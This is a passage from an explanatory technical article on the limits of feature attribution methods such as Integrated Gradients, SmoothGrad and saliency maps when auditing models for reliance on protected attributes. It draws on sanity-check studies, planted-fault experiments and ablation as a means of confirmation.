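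Three ways in which a numerical feature x could enter an additive model show the idea. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0:

| Function of x | Value at 0 | Value at ½ | Value at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4ReLU(x − ½) − 2ReLU(x) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Linearity and completeness together force the score to equal the function's value at 1 minus its value at 0. All three scores are therefore zero, although raising x would increase the first output, decrease the second and leave the third unchanged. The plain gradient distinguishes all three, but it fails on the loan model, where Integrated Gradients succeeds.

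The theorem generalises this construction. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because the function can take any shape needed between the input and the baseline. Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours. In the worst case over models, the rates of correct decisions for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

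The proof requires models that can represent piecewise-linear functions, as ReLU networks can. Networks made only of tanh, GELU or SiLU units can't represent these functions exactly, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. But they can approximate such functions very closely, so using these activations is a weak defence against the theorem's conclusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions are more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores could be used to infer how the output responds when a feature moves by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to nearby inputs) did much better on some tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing.

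These questions were about small changes, which methods with a distant baseline aren't designed to measure. An auditor can instead choose a baseline that differs from the applicant only in the protected attribute. Completeness then guarantees that the attribute's score is the exact effect of the change on the model's output. But the auditor can get the same number without an attribution method, by running the model on both inputs and subtracting the outputs.

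### From a high score to "the model uses it"

A high score can be an artefact of the attribution method. For example, LRP scores can become very large because the pre-activation of a sigmoid or softplus unit is close to zero.

A correct score can also fail to correspond to any realistic change. Suppose a table records the protected attribute twice, in columns a and c, and the model computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(c). At a = c = 1, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both give the columns scores of 1 and −1, respectively. But the two columns always agree, so the attribute never affects anyone's result.

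An audit also assumes that the attribution map depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps didn't, however many layers the researchers randomised. With gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but an outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network computes.

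In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. The Integrated Gradients map for such a network still showed a recognisable digit, and an analyst could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

A method can pass these tests without being faithful, and failing them is weaker evidence against it than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. In a picture with a single object, two very different networks may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

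Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, give a recent example of a convincing attribution map that is wrong about what a network relies on. They added a fixed rule, inspired by the Game of Life, to networks with tanh units. It adjusts each unit's output according to the values around it in the layer's input. In a fully connected digit classifier with this rule, the gradient was concentrated on the digit. Yet replacing background pixels with noise reduced accuracy to 79.8%, while replacing the same number of digit pixels reduced it only to 85.3%.

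Blocking the gradient that passes through the fixed rule revealed the cause. The remaining gradient, which passes through the learned weights, averaged 4 × 10⁻¹³ per pixel, compared with 4 × 10⁻² before. The map therefore showed where the rule was sensitive, and training never changes the rule. The gradient through the rule contains no slopes of the activation function, so measuring the saturation of the tanh units wouldn't have explained the map. In the convolutional network, the same noise test supported the map. Noise on the digit cut accuracy to 60.5%, while noise on the background left it at 96.3%.

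### Six checks

An auditor can catch many of these errors by running the following checks in order. The loan model shows which errors each check can detect or miss.

1. Measure how many units are saturated or dead on the audit data. In the loan model, the tanh unit has a slope below 0.01 for every applicant with a = 1, which rules out gradient × input. A low share of such units doesn't clear a model, because a single saturated unit may carry the protected attribute. The output can also be flat when every unit is active, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x above 1.

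2. Choose a method that suits the activation function. Tanh calls for Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, sigmoid and softplus rule out the ε-rule of LRP, and gated layers need a rule for products. In a pure ReLU network, gradient × input and LRP are the same calculation, so their agreement confirms nothing. A suitable method can still give a misleading answer with the wrong baseline.

3. Verify that the scores add up to the change in output, and increase the number of steps until they stop changing. If Integrated Gradients uses five steps and takes the slope at the end of each, a scores 0.70 instead of 0.995, and the total falls short by 0.30. This check can't detect credit given to the wrong feature. It also misses effects that cancel between the baseline and the input, as in the three functions above.

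4. Confirm the result by ablation. Changing a from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.995. But if the model contained tanh(3a + 3c), with c a proxy that equals a, removing a alone would lower the output by only 0.005, because c keeps the unit saturated. Integrated Gradients would give each of them 0.5. The auditor should therefore also remove suspected proxies together with the attribute, which here lowers the output by 1.

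5. Repeat the attribution under small noise. If a and b each vary by up to 0.1, the gradient × input score of a stays between 0.018 and 0.048, and that of b between 0.09 and 0.11. The ranking never changes, although it is wrong. Noise exposes unstable scores, such as those near a ReLU's kink, but not consistent errors.

6. Declare any smoothing. A report that uses SmoothGrad or β-smoothing should state the amount of noise or the value of β and, for β-smoothing, how far the altered network's predictions differ from the original's. Close agreement on average can hide a large difference for the group that the audit concerns.

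These checks assume that nobody has tried to deceive the auditor. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that gradient-based attributions are easy to manipulate without changing a model's predictions. If the developer has a motive to hide a feature, the auditor should trust ablation more than any attribution map.

### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well attributions expose faults by building a fault into a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a ReLU network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

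The maps highlighted the background. Their similarity to a reference map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. But this comparison is partly circular because the researchers weighted the reference by each method's own map of the empty background. Against a plain mask of the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

The attribution maps did little to help find mislabelled training images, because they looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one. In a study with 54 people, participants rated the background-dependent model lower than a normal one, but some still recommended it for sale. For mislabelled data, they relied mainly on the model's predictions rather than the maps.

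An audit must also avoid false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a tag to the images of one class and trained networks that relied on it. They also trained normal networks, for which adding the tag hardly ever changed the prediction to that class. They then gave both kinds of network tagged images and measured how closely each map matched one that highlights only the tag:

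| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dog photographs, relies on tag | Dog photographs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly whether or not the network relied on it. The gradient maps highlighted it slightly more when the network did not rely on it. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network relies on the tag. Adding the tag to other images and checking whether the predictions change is a much better test, and the researchers used it to establish which networks relied on the tag.

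The methods did worst when the auditor didn't know what to look for. Maps for images without the tag gave no clear warning because they can't highlight a tag that isn't there. All the methods also did poorly with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. In a study with 200 people, those who saw SmoothGrad maps didn't clearly reject the faulty model, whether or not they had been told about possible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

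Recent studies vary the strength of the fault. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to a growing share of the dog images in the training set. As the patch became more common, the network mistook patched ships for dogs more often, and a larger share of the attribution fell on the patch. This method also traces predictions back to training images, so the result may not carry over to ordinary heatmaps. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains separate classifiers at 11 shortcut rates, from 0% to 100%, and checks whether attributions to real concepts track the measured reliance on the shortcut. This is a stricter test than checking only whether a map highlights the shortcut.

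To check whether an image model uses a protected attribute, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares it with a second classifier that predicts that attribute. Nobody has to mark suspicious regions first. If both models rank the image regions in a similar order, the audited model may be using the attribute. The rankings could also agree because one region is informative for both tasks, so this result needs confirming.

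Handmade networks give the most certain reference answers. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides many of them as unit tests, but performance on these tests may not carry over to real models. Higgs and colleagues derived reference answers for their Lorenz-63 network from the governing equations. The sizes of each method's scores mostly correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the question that the method answers, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference for a different question. Choosing the wrong kind of method can therefore produce very misleading scores even when the calculation is correct.

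The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data, yet its explanations departed most from the equations in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Since the gradient is an exact derivative of the network, the mismatch between the gradient and the equations there must come from what the network learned. Small errors don't grow quickly in these regions, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses its inputs in the expected way. A strange attribution map may reflect what the model learned rather than a fault in the attribution method.

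### Leads and confirmation

Given these results, attributions are more useful for deciding what to test than for drawing conclusions. In a model with 200 features, one gradient calculation scores every feature for an applicant, while testing the removal of every pair takes 19,900 runs. An attribution can also point to features that single ablations miss, as with the proxy in tanh(3a + 3c).

Direct testing can support stronger conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying enough random changes to a feature detects any sizeable response, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give a chance of over 90% of detecting such a response, with no false alarms. For a single feature, five runs are enough. The number of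 runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so using an attribution method to shortlist features can save many runs.

A common objection to ablation is that it has the same artefacts as deletion tests. Unusual inputs can make a feature look too important, while values filled in from neighbouring features can preserve some of its information and make it look less important than it is, as Hsieh and colleagues point out. Their adversarial replacement ranked attribution methods most consistently in 30 of 48 settings, but they warn that a consistent ranking can still be biased. Cohen and Gilmore's test has a similar weakness, because noise on a black background may disrupt a network that never used the background as evidence. For weather data, Higgs and colleagues recommend changing physically linked variables together, since changing one alone can produce an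 impossible state.

The strength of this objection depends on the data. In a loan model, it is fairly weak because the replacement for a protected attribute is a value that other applicants really have, though the auditor should watch for impossible combinations of features. Images have no such natural replacement, so a conclusion should hold for several different replacements. Attributions have the same problem, because methods with a baseline also run the network on artificial images. The plain gradient is computed at the real input, but it measures only sensitivity and would not have revealed the problem in the loan model.
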